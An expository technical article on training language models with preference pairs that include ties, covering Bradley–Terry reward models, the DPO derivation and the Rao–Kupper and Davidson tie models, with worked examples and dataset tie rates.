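# Tie-aware reward models and direct preference objectives for language models

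## Preference pairs, reward models and direct preference optimization

Tie-aware preference learning trains language models on pairs of answers that a judge finds equally good, as well as pairs in which one answer is better. Most training methods discard the equal pairs. Those that keep them modify two standard tools, the reward model and direct preference optimization (DPO), so this section starts with how both work when every comparison has a winner.

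A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Pre-training on a large body of text gives it fluency and general knowledge, and supervised fine-tuning on sample answers then teaches it to respond to a request instead of continuing it. Preference training usually comes next. It uses comparisons between answers because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), judgements about which of two answers is better are often easier to collect than good answers written by experts.

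### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two answers y₁ and y₂, and a label comparing them. The answers usually come from language models, and the label may come from a person, another language model or an automatic quality score. In a clear pair, the label identifies the better answer, written as y₁ in the formulas below. In a tied pair, either a judge rated the two answers equally good or someone constructed the pair so that they would be.

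To learn from such labels one needs a model of how they arise. Nearly all the work in this area uses the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a numerical quality r, its reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another is

p(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), which is the logistic function σ applied to the reward margin d = r₁ − r₂. The first answer has a 50% chance of winning at a margin of 0, 73% at a margin of 1, and 98% at a margin of 4.

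The win probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the rewards have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change any win probability. A reward of 3 for an answer to one prompt therefore cannot be compared with a reward of 1 for an answer to another, because each preference pair contains only answers to the same prompt.

### The reward model as logistic regression

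A reward model is a network that estimates r. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: take a language model, feed it the prompt and the answer together, and attach a small linear layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. Training runs both answers of a pair through the network and computes

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

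This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the observed label, so minimising it over the data set is maximum likelihood estimation. It is a form of logistic regression. The usual version predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measured features. Here the predictor is the difference between two outputs of one neural network, and the outcome is always "the first answer won" because the preferred answer is always listed first. There is no intercept because the order of the answers should not give either one an advantage.

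The loss is large when the network ranks the pair incorrectly, and it shrinks towards zero, without reaching it, as the margin grows in the right direction. Even when the margin is already wide, widening it further reduces the loss slightly. This does little harm on a pair with an obvious winner, and Lambert reports that the common practice of training for a single pass over the data also limits overfitting.

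### From a reward to a trained model

The older route to a preference-trained model uses the reward model as a target for reinforcement learning. The language model, which this literature calls the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards answers that score well. Left unchecked, the process would move the policy into regions where the reward model is inaccurate, or concentrate it on a handful of high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore contains a penalty:

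maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over answers sampled from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over answers sampled from π, of the logarithm of the answer's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The setting β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a larger β keeps π closer to π_ref.

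Optimising this by reinforcement learning requires keeping several networks in memory and sampling new text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues avoided both the separate reward model and the sampling. Their derivation has three steps.

First, solve the objective on paper. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra shows that the objective for a prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first of these terms. The second is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. So the ideal policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied up or down according to its reward. The formula is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over every possible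 answer to obtain Z(x).

Second, turn the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Any reward can thus be written in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability of the answer to the reference policy's. The second term is still impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt.

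Third, take the difference between two answers to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels, leaving

d = β log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)).

The margin is computable, since each probability comes from running a model over a known text. The cancellation also loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards which differ only by a prompt-dependent term produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and that, under mild assumptions, every such class of rewards contains one that some policy expresses.

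The expression for d comes entirely from the KL-regularised objective. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, observe that the expression does not depend on any assumption about how judges make comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model enters only afterwards, when σ converts the margin into a win probability, so another model of comparisons can replace it. Options include the older statistical models by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, which give a tie its own probability.

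### The DPO loss and its gradient

With the Bradley–Terry model in that place, the DPO loss for a pair is the reward-model loss again, with implicit rewards standing in for the network's scores:

loss = −log σ(d).

Its gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters, is

−β · σ(−d) · [∇ log π(y₁|x) − ∇ log π(y₂|x)].

The bracket sets the direction of the update, so a training step against this gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The factor σ(−d) weights each pair by the probability that the current model assigns to the wrong outcome, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly count most and pairs that it already ranks well count little. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can cause the language model to degenerate.

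Suppose training has made the preferred answer about twenty times as probable as it was under the reference policy, a log-ratio of +3, and has cut the other answer's probability to about a third of its reference value, a log-ratio of −1. At β = 0.5 the implicit rewards are 1.5 and −0.5, the margin d is 2, and the model's probability that the preferred answer wins is σ(2), or 0.88. The loss on the pair is 0.13 and its weight is 0.12. If the label were reversed, the margin would be −2 and the weight 0.88, more than seven times as large. The table gives the same quantities for a range of margins.

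| Margin d | Win probability σ(d) | Loss | Weight σ(−d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training normally begins with the policy equal to the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair starts in the row for d = 0, with a weight of one half. The starting weight is the same whether one response was far better or the judge could barely separate the two, because the label records only which response won, not by how much.

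With a smaller β, the same margin needs a larger gap between the two log-ratios. In the example, a margin of 2 needed a gap of 4 at β = 0.5. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports using β = 0.1, at which the same margin needs a gap of 20. That gap is less extreme than it sounds for a long answer, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over all its tokens. Published settings vary widely. Chen and colleagues use 0.7 in one of their translation experiments, while *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduced a data set of rated answers for training reward models, gives a KL penalty of 0.001 for its DPO runs.

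The loss does not control the level of either probability. Log-ratios of −1 and −5 at β = 0.5 give the same margin of 2 as the example above, yet both answers have become less likely than before training. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes this as a known weakness of DPO that is worst when the two answers differ by only a few words. The report's remedy is an extra term that penalises any fall in the preferred answer's probability. The Llama 3 recipe addresses the same problem by adding a small term that directly rewards the preferred answer's likelihood.

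DPO spread quickly because it takes relatively little computation. In the original DPO experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it worked at least as well as reinforcement learning for controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Meta also tried reinforcement learning for Llama 3 and found that DPO took less computation on large models and performed better, especially on tests of instruction following.

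### No outcome for "equal"

Neither the reward-model loss nor the DPO loss can represent a judgement that two answers are equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities that y₁ wins and that y₂ wins add up to one, which leaves no probability for a tie. Even a margin of zero means only that each answer has a 50% chance of winning.

That leaves two easy options for anyone with a tied pair and an ordinary loss. One is a forced choice, where they pick a winner anyway. The pair then enters training at weight one half like every other, and the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, so the model learns a preference that the judge did not have. If the chosen winner is longer or has more bullet points, the model may also learn to prefer length or bullet points.

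The other approach is to drop the pair. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported training on pairs whose winner annotators had marked "better" or "significantly better" and discarding pairs with similar answers. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba, reported pairing only the highest- and lowest-scoring of several sampled answers. *HelpSteer2* discarded every pair whose two answers had identical helpfulness scores, which left 7,221 pairs for DPO.

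Later recipes follow much the same practices. The Bielik developers used a reward model to select pairs with enough distinction between the preferred and the rejected answer. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026), which generates its own training tasks and scores, removes pairs with equal scores before DPO. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) instead always prefers the answer from the larger of two models, with no judge comparing the texts, so equally good answers still receive a ranking. These are only a few recipes, and other developers may well treat equal pairs differently.

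There is a sensible case for dropping tied pairs because, as Chen and colleagues point out, human judges are likely to be less consistent about which of two similar answers is better, which makes a winner's label on such a pair very noisy. But the comparison is still informative, because if a judge finds two answers equal, the margin between their rewards should be close to zero. That annotation also costs as much as any other. A data set of only clear pairs provides no direct evidence of which differences do not matter to the judge.

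## What a tie can mean

A tie between two answers can mean several things. The answers may be equally good, or differ by too little for the judge to notice. Each may be better in a different respect. Both may be correct, or both bad. A tie can also result when several judges have clear preferences that cancel out. A training method that pulls the reward margin towards zero treats the rewards as equal in all these cases, although zero is the wrong margin for some of them.

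### Five situations behind one label

A tie is simplest when two responses are equally good. Suppose a user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" Both questions request information the assistant needs, and the user has little reason to prefer either. A margin of zero describes this pair well.

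A tie can hide a small difference in quality. Suppose two summaries of a long report are identical except that one gives a figure as 12.4% where the report has 12.6%. A judge who reads quickly will call a tie, while one who checks the figures will prefer the correct summary. Coarse rating scales also hide small differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators score each answer from 1 to 5 and then compare the two directly. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer. One answer may therefore have been better in close to half of the equal-score pairs that the HelpSteer2 developers dropped before DPO.

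Some instructions also ask for a tie when the judge is unsure. A prompt in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tells a language-model judge to declare a tie if the outputs are of equal quality or if it cannot decide which is better.

Some ties are trade-offs, in which each answer is better on a different criterion. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to combine two common painkillers. One answer covers doses, timing and warning signs but gets one dose wrong, and the other is accurate but gives little more than a "yes". A judge who values completeness and accuracy equally might call this a tie. The margin is zero only because, at that judge's weights, a large difference in completeness cancels a large difference in accuracy. The developer of a medical assistant would probably want the accurate answer to rank higher. MultiPref, a data set in which four people compared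 each pair of answers, keeps some of this information. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref's annotators recorded separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

Two answers can also tie because both are correct. If two models are asked for seven times eight and both answer 56, the judge has no reason to prefer either. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found this pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. They also found that rating systems predicted results slightly better when they ignored draws, and concluded that a draw is weak evidence that two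 models are equally able. This is less of a problem for a reward model because it scores individual answers, and two correct answers to an easy question can deserve equal rewards even if one of the models is much stronger.

Pairs of bad answers are more troublesome. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an efficient way to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One answer offers the Pollard rho algorithm, which factorises numbers, and the other offers the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither solves the problem, but a judge might still think one mistake is worse.

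Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", and Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, give a simple model of the second. If the voter perceives qualities q₁ and q₂ and accepts nothing below a threshold r, the voter rejects both answers when

max(q₁, q₂) < r.

This condition can hold even when q₁ and q₂ differ widely, because the better answer may still fall short. Across 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of votes for a winner fell by 1.62 points and the share of ties stayed flat. In aggregate, the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, which suggests that many rejected pairs contain an answer that voters could recognise as better.

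A judge who votes "both bad" may still think one answer is better than the other. Pulling the pair's margin to zero would erase that difference. It also wouldn't make either answer less likely, because the margin only compares the two answers with each other. People often merge "both bad" votes with ties anyway. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark that ranks coding agents by the games they build, counts either vote as half a win for each side. That may be acceptable in a ranking, but a training set built the same way would label some pairs equal that no judge had called equal.

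### Indifference and disagreement

The last kind of tie arises when judges disagree. One MultiPref prompt is about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is a 356-word list of factors such as style and personal preference, and the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on the recipient. Some people want the list and others want the short reply.

Suppose half the judges have a margin of +4 between two such answers and the other half have a margin of −4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each judge picks their favourite 98% of the time, but the pooled votes split evenly and the single margin that fits them best is zero. Judges with no preference would produce the same votes. Uneven splits can be ambiguous too. If three quarters of the judges have a margin of +4 and one quarter have a margin of −4, the pooled margin is about 1, the same as if all the judges mildly preferred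 the same answer.

A zero margin is therefore a fair summary of the average preference when users are evenly split, but it doesn't distinguish a split from two equally good answers. If the answers are equally good, the model can give either one, but if users are split, half of them get an answer they strongly dislike whichever one it gives. A developer who knew about the split could train the model to ask how much detail the user wants, or could adapt the answer to the user.

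Some methods use the same label whether everyone is indifferent between two answers or the population is evenly split. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, for example, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) convert "same as" into 0.5 and interpret that number as the share of the population that prefers the first answer.

Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two data sets that had been released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who could choose a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those its developers left out for high disagreement, and three to five people scored each answer. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers,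 unless all of them had only slight preferences or none. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, which can overlap. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref examples and 44% of the HelpSteer2 examples. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, prompts with more than one valid reading to 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. The exact shares are uncertain because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on the categories. But the result is hard to reconcile with the usual assumption that a dissenting vote is a mistake.

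Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on these data, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and tested them on held-out pairs. They measured how decisive each model was by the average win probability it gave to whichever answer it favoured. The MultiPref results were as follows.

| Held-out pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 |
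| Most annotators called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Annotators diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The models were less decisive about ties, but they were as decisive about pairs that split the annotators as about pairs with an agreed winner. Majority voting makes this likely, since it treats a three-to-one split as a clear preference. Training on every vote made the models more cautious about all pairs but did not separate splits from agreed winners. On HelpSteer2, models trained on majority labels were slightly more decisive about agreed winners (0.75) than about splits (0.72).

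A small margin is therefore a poor sign of disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues used it to pick out diverging pairs, it scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They did better with a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer. An answer that some people love and others hate can then have a middling mean and a large variance. This model scored 0.62 and 0.58 and predicted which answer people preferred as well as the ordinary model did, but it would still miss many splits.

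Language-model judges, which label much of the training data, have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge on MultiPref, and it picked a winner in 74% of diverging pairs, 73% of pairs with an agreed winner, and 43% of pairs that most people had called ties.

When users are split over a pair of responses, giving both the same reward (a zero margin) is still better than a confident preference that half the users do not share. Zhang and colleagues themselves treat equal rewards as acceptable.

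### How often people record a tie

People often choose a tie when they have the option. The table gives tie rates from public voting sites and from paid or organised annotation. The second row comes from *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, and the third from *RSI Arena* (2026), which collected votes over four days at a conference and online. The last comes from *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a corpus of human comparisons between arguments.

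| Data | Ties | "Both are bad" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 1.8 million votes, 2023–24 | 18.7% | 17.0% | Chen, Zheng and Zhu |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 29.4% | not listed separately | *TODO* |
| RSI Arena, 1,291 valid votes | 12.3% | 10.0% | *RSI Arena* |
| MultiPref, individual annotations | 26.3% | not listed separately | *ResponseRank* |
| Webis-ArgQuality-20, by criterion | 14.4–17.6% | not listed separately | *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* |

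Much of the variation probably comes from what counts as a tie. Tang and colleagues put draws at 30–40% in each of three Arena data sets, about twice the 18.7% in the first row. Adding the "both are bad" votes in that row gives 35.7%, so Tang and colleagues probably counted both labels as draws. Trade-offs between criteria cannot explain the ties in the argument corpus, because its judges compared arguments on logic, rhetoric and dialectic separately, and each criterion still produced ties in about one comparison in six.

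If ties reflect small differences, they should be more common between closely matched models, but the evidence is mixed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of Chatbot Arena models, and 21.1% for pairs whose decisive votes split almost evenly. Tang and colleagues found hardly any relation between draws and the gap in the two models' overall ratings. The first comparison is more direct because it uses votes on the same two models, whereas an overall rating averages over many opponents. If Tang and colleagues did count "both are bad" votes as draws, that would also have made the relation harder to detect.

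Individual tie votes are also noisy. In *VisionArena* (2024), a collection of votes on answers about images, users and experts agreed on 72% of battles when the researchers left out ties and 56% when they included them. Agreement among experts fell from 77% to 59%. Some of that drop is expected because ties add a third possible label, but a single tie vote is still weaker evidence than several people calling the same tie.

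### Near-ties in forced-choice data

Some data sets give judges no way to record a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* removed the option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for differences. Annotators chose among six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or said that neither answer was valid. The developers scored the grades from −3 to 3 with no zero, averaged the three most similar votes on each pair and rounded the result. They dropped pairs where those three votes spanned more than two points.

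Averaging the votes reintroduced ties. After that filter, which had removed the strong splits, 22% of pairs had a rounded average of zero, and the developers excluded these too. With three votes, the rules allow a rounded average of zero only when two annotators call one answer slightly better and the third calls the other slightly better. The annotators disagreed on these pairs, but weak preferences in opposite directions are also what one would expect from people who saw little difference and had to choose.

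*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a similar procedure and published the zero-average pairs, but left them out of reward-model training. How often such pairs arose seems to depend partly on who annotated them. Most averages clustered around a definite preference for one answer in the three subsets annotated through one company, but around zero in the multilingual subset, which another company handled. The researchers suggest that the companies may have trained annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

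Older forced-choice data contain unmarked near-ties. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) looked for them in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between assistant answers. They used margins from ten reward models that another group had trained on the data. The two questions about a running routine come from this collection, where the first is the "preferred" answer. Its average margin over the second was 0.0027, which corresponds to a win probability of 50.07%. The standard deviation across the ten models was 0.22, so a typical model's estimate was somewhere between 45% and 55%. Another pair responds to a request for help with buying a men's suit. One answer asks about the price range and the other about measurements, and the average margin was 0.00019.

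A third pair also had an average margin of 0.0 but looks less like equal quality. The user asks about the meaning and themes of *Oliver Twist*. The preferred answer lists several themes in fragments, while the other discusses poverty and homelessness at more length. One reader might want breadth and another an explanation, so this could be a trade-off between the two or a split among readers. The margin doesn't show which, because ordinary reward models can assign near-zero margins in any of these cases. HH-RLHF also publishes only one label per pair, which can't show a split.

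## The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models of ties

If judges can answer "equal", a model of their labels needs three probabilities: that the first answer wins, that the second wins, and that they tie. Statisticians studied ties long before language models, largely for taste tests and consumer research. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, notes that the right treatment of ties depends on the purpose. Earlier work had shown that leaving out ties gives the most powerful test of whether people prefer one product to another at all, but someone estimating market share has to account for the customers with no preference. A reward model is closer to the market share case, because it estimates the size of a difference as well as its direction.

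Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) each extended the Bradley–Terry model by adding a single tie parameter, ν. Both models give probabilities that depend only on the reward margin d. Below, "win" means that the first answer wins and "loss" means that the second does.

### Rao and Kupper: a threshold of perception

Suppose a judge perceives the margin d as d + ε, where the error ε follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. If the judge picks the first answer whenever d + ε is above zero, the first answer wins with probability σ(d). This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the judge must pick a winner, however small the perceived difference.

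According to Chen and colleagues, Rao and Kupper thought this unrealistic because some judges cannot detect small differences, so they introduced a threshold α. The judge declares a win if d + ε is above α, a loss if it is below −α, and a tie if it falls between the two. In 1960, Glenn and David had proposed a similar model with normally distributed errors.

The first answer wins when ε is greater than α − d. The logistic distribution is symmetric around zero, so the probability of this is σ(d − α). Swapping the answers changes the sign of d, which gives the probability of a loss, and the tie takes the remainder:

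P(win) = σ(d − α)

P(loss) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α).

The tie parameter is ν = exp(α). Writing a for exp(d), the win probability is a/(a + ν) and the loss probability is 1/(1 + νa). Subtracting both from one leaves (ν² − 1)a / [(a + ν)(1 + νa)], so

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) · P(win) · P(loss).

### Davidson: a tie as a third option

Davidson started from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. According to Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, the axiom implies that the probability of choosing an option from a set is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. The odds between any two options are then the ratio of their strengths, whatever else is in the set. With two options, and an answer's strength set to exp(r), this is the Bradley–Terry model.

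Davidson kept this ratio for wins and losses, and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the other two probabilities:

P(win) / P(loss) = exp(d)

P(tie) = 2ν · √(P(win) · P(loss)).

The first condition gives P(loss) = exp(−d) · P(win). Substituting this into the second gives P(tie) = 2ν · exp(−d/2) · P(win). The three probabilities must add up to one, so

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν · exp(−d/2)).

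Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, reports that Davidson used the geometric mean because the logarithms of the strengths form a linear scale. These logarithms are the rewards, so the geometric mean of two strengths corresponds to the midpoint between two rewards. A tie therefore behaves like a third option with reward (r₁ + r₂)/2 + log 2ν, and the judge chooses among the three by Luce's rule. A tie is most likely when the two answers' rewards are close, because the midpoint is then close to both. As the rewards move apart, the better answer's reward rises further above the midpoint, and that answer usually wins.

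### What the tie parameter means

Setting ν = 1 in the Rao–Kupper model makes the threshold zero, so ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Davidson's model reduces to Bradley–Terry at ν = 0.

Other values of ν are easiest to interpret through the probability of a tie between equally good answers (d = 0). This probability is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) in the Rao–Kupper model and ν/(ν + 1) in Davidson's. Chen and colleagues use ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson, so equally good answers tie half the time in both models. For a judge who ties such answers only a fifth of the time, the values are 1.5 and 0.25. In general, the two models have the same tie rate at d = 0 when the Rao–Kupper ν is one plus twice the Davidson ν.

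In the Rao–Kupper model, ν also measures the judge's sensitivity. At ν = 3, the threshold α is log 3, or about 1.10. The logistic error has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so this judge ignores perceived differences smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations of that error.

Notation varies between papers. Liu and colleagues write θ for the Rao–Kupper ν and call the model "Bradley–Terry with ties". Firth and colleagues write Davidson's 2ν as δ, and Bradley writes it as ν, so ν = 1 in Chen and colleagues' notation is ν = 2 in Bradley's.

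The tie rate for answers of equal quality is higher than the tie rate in a whole data set, because most pairs differ somewhat in quality. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a median tie rate of 21.1% between closely matched models, which would put the Rao–Kupper ν at about 1.5 if those models' answers were always of equal quality. But two models of similar strength often give one good and one bad answer to the same question, and such pairs tie less often. The tie rate for answers of equal quality must therefore be above 21%, though the votes don't show whether it reaches one half. Chen and colleagues assumed one half and did not estimate it, although they note that ν can be tuned.

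Statisticians usually estimate ν and the strengths together by maximum likelihood. In Davidson's model, these estimates make the expected number of ties equal to the observed number, as Firth and colleagues explain.

### How much a tie counts

The formulas for P(tie) also show what a tie contributes to the estimated rewards. Taking logarithms in the Rao–Kupper model gives

log P(tie) = log P(win) + log P(loss) + constant,

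where the constant depends only on ν. For a fixed ν, observing one tie is therefore the same evidence about the rewards as observing one win for each answer. In Davidson's model the square root halves both terms, so a tie counts as half a win for each answer.

As a result, if every item meets every other item equally often, Davidson's model ranks the items by estimated strength exactly as a points table would, with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν. This is useful for a leaderboard of models but matters less for a reward model, since a particular answer may appear in only one or two pairs. Whether a tie counts as a whole win or half a win matters more for a reward model, because it affects how strongly each tied pair pulls the margin towards zero when the tie models serve as training losses.

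### The two models side by side

The table gives the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss when ν makes equal answers tie half the time.

| Margin d | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 0 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.50 / 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 / 0 / 0.27 | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.47 / 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.88 / 0 / 0.12 | 0.71 / 0.25 / 0.04 | 0.53 / 0.39 / 0.07 |
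| 4 | 0.98 / 0 / 0.02 | 0.95 / 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.78 / 0.21 / 0.01 |

Ties are most likely at a margin of zero in both models, but their probability falls more slowly in Davidson's as the margin grows. At large margins d, the tie probability shrinks in proportion to exp(−d) in the Rao–Kupper model and exp(−d/2) in Davidson's.

The models also differ in the margin at which a win becomes more likely than a tie. In the Rao–Kupper model, the two are equally likely when (ν² − 1) · P(loss) = 1, so at ν = 3, P(loss) is 1/8. Since P(loss) is 1/(1 + 3 exp(d)), this happens at exp(d) = 7/3, or d = log(7/3), about 0.85. In Davidson's model, it happens when the better answer's reward equals that of the tie option. The better answer is d/2 above the midpoint and the tie option is log 2 above it, so d = 2 log 2, about 1.39. Labeling each pair with its most likely outcome therefore gives more ties under Davidson's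 model, given the same margins. If equal answers tie less than a third of the time, "tie" is never the most likely label in either model.

Much of the gap between the columns comes from the units of reward, so a tie probability of a fifth at a margin of 4 is less implausible than it may look. Davidson's model at d = 3.4 gives 0.71 / 0.26 / 0.02, almost the same as Rao–Kupper at d = 2. At d = 1.6 it gives 0.48 / 0.43 / 0.10, which is close to Rao–Kupper at d = 1. A separate reward model can learn margins 60% or 70% larger and fit nearly the same labels. In DPO, larger margins require the policy to change more unless the developer also raises β.

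This helps to explain why Bradley found that the two models give very similar results in applications, and called the choice between them "a matter of intuitive appeal". Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, fitted two related models to a data set that Rao and Kupper, Davidson, and Glenn and David all used, and these also gave similar results. In the data, thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs, on a seven-grade scale with "no preference" in the middle. With only three grades, one of Agresti's models becomes the Rao–Kupper model and the other becomes Davidson's, apart from a change of scale. Their misfit scores on the seven-grade data were 49.8 and 48.2, where a correct model would be expected to score about 53, and both put the ribbons in the same order.

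This dataset is too small to test both models' assumption that ties are most common between equal items. It has 43 ties in 300 comparisons, with 30 comparisons for each pair of ribbons. One pair split the decisive votes 13 to 13 and had four ties, while another split them 21 to 3 and had six. Chance could easily produce that difference.

### Where Rao–Kupper departs from Luce's rule

Take two answers with strengths 2 and 1, and let ν = 3. The Rao–Kupper win probability is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40, and the loss probability is 1/(1 + 6), or 0.14. The odds are 2.8 to 1, but Luce's rule requires 2 to 1. Davidson's model at ν = 1 gives 0.34 and 0.17, which keeps the ratio at 2. For any margin, the Rao–Kupper odds are

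P(win) / P(loss) = exp(d) · (1 + ν exp(d)) / (exp(d) + ν).

The fraction equals 1 when the answers are equal and approaches ν as the margin grows. At d = 2 and ν = 3, it is 2.2, so the odds are 16.5 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1.

The Rao–Kupper threshold removes the least reliable judgements. When the perceived difference is tiny, there is a good chance that the judge's error has reversed it. A judge who calls those cases ties will therefore be right more often in the rest. Many real judges probably behave like this, so breaking Luce's rule isn't a strong objection to the model.

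The models can be tested by showing the same pairs to two groups of judges and giving only one group a tie button. Under Davidson's model, adding the button reduces both answers' votes by the same proportion, so the odds among decisive votes stay at exp(d). Under the Rao–Kupper model, the group with the button should produce more lopsided decisive votes. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) mentions a simple way to avoid ties, which is to present the two items repeatedly until the judge decides. The models also differ in what they predict for this method. If each attempt is independent, the final choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly under Davidson's assumptions. Under Rao and Kupper's, they favour the better answer more strongly than Bradley–Terry would predict.

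### Which judges fit which model

The Rao–Kupper model suits a judge who forms one overall impression of the difference and ignores it if it is small. The hurried reader who misses a wrong figure in a summary is roughly this kind of judge. The model also suits an automatic metric that scores both answers and reports a tie when the scores differ by less than a fixed amount, if the metric's errors are roughly logistic.

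One labelling procedure produces Davidson's model exactly, although it is harder to picture a person who follows the model. A language-model judge compares each pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and the developer records a tie if the verdicts conflict. If each verdict follows the Bradley–Terry model with margin m and the errors in the two runs are independent, the first answer wins both times with probability σ(m)², the second wins both times with probability σ(−m)², and the verdicts conflict with probability 2σ(m)σ(−m). These are Davidson's probabilities with ν = 1 and d = 2m.

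The judge may also favour whichever answer comes first. Bradley describes a model of order effects that multiplies an item's strength by a constant, which is the same as adding a constant b to its reward. With this bias, the labels still follow Davidson's model at d = 2m, but ν rises to (exp(b) + exp(−b))/2. With b = 1, ν is 1.54 and equal answers tie 61% of the time.

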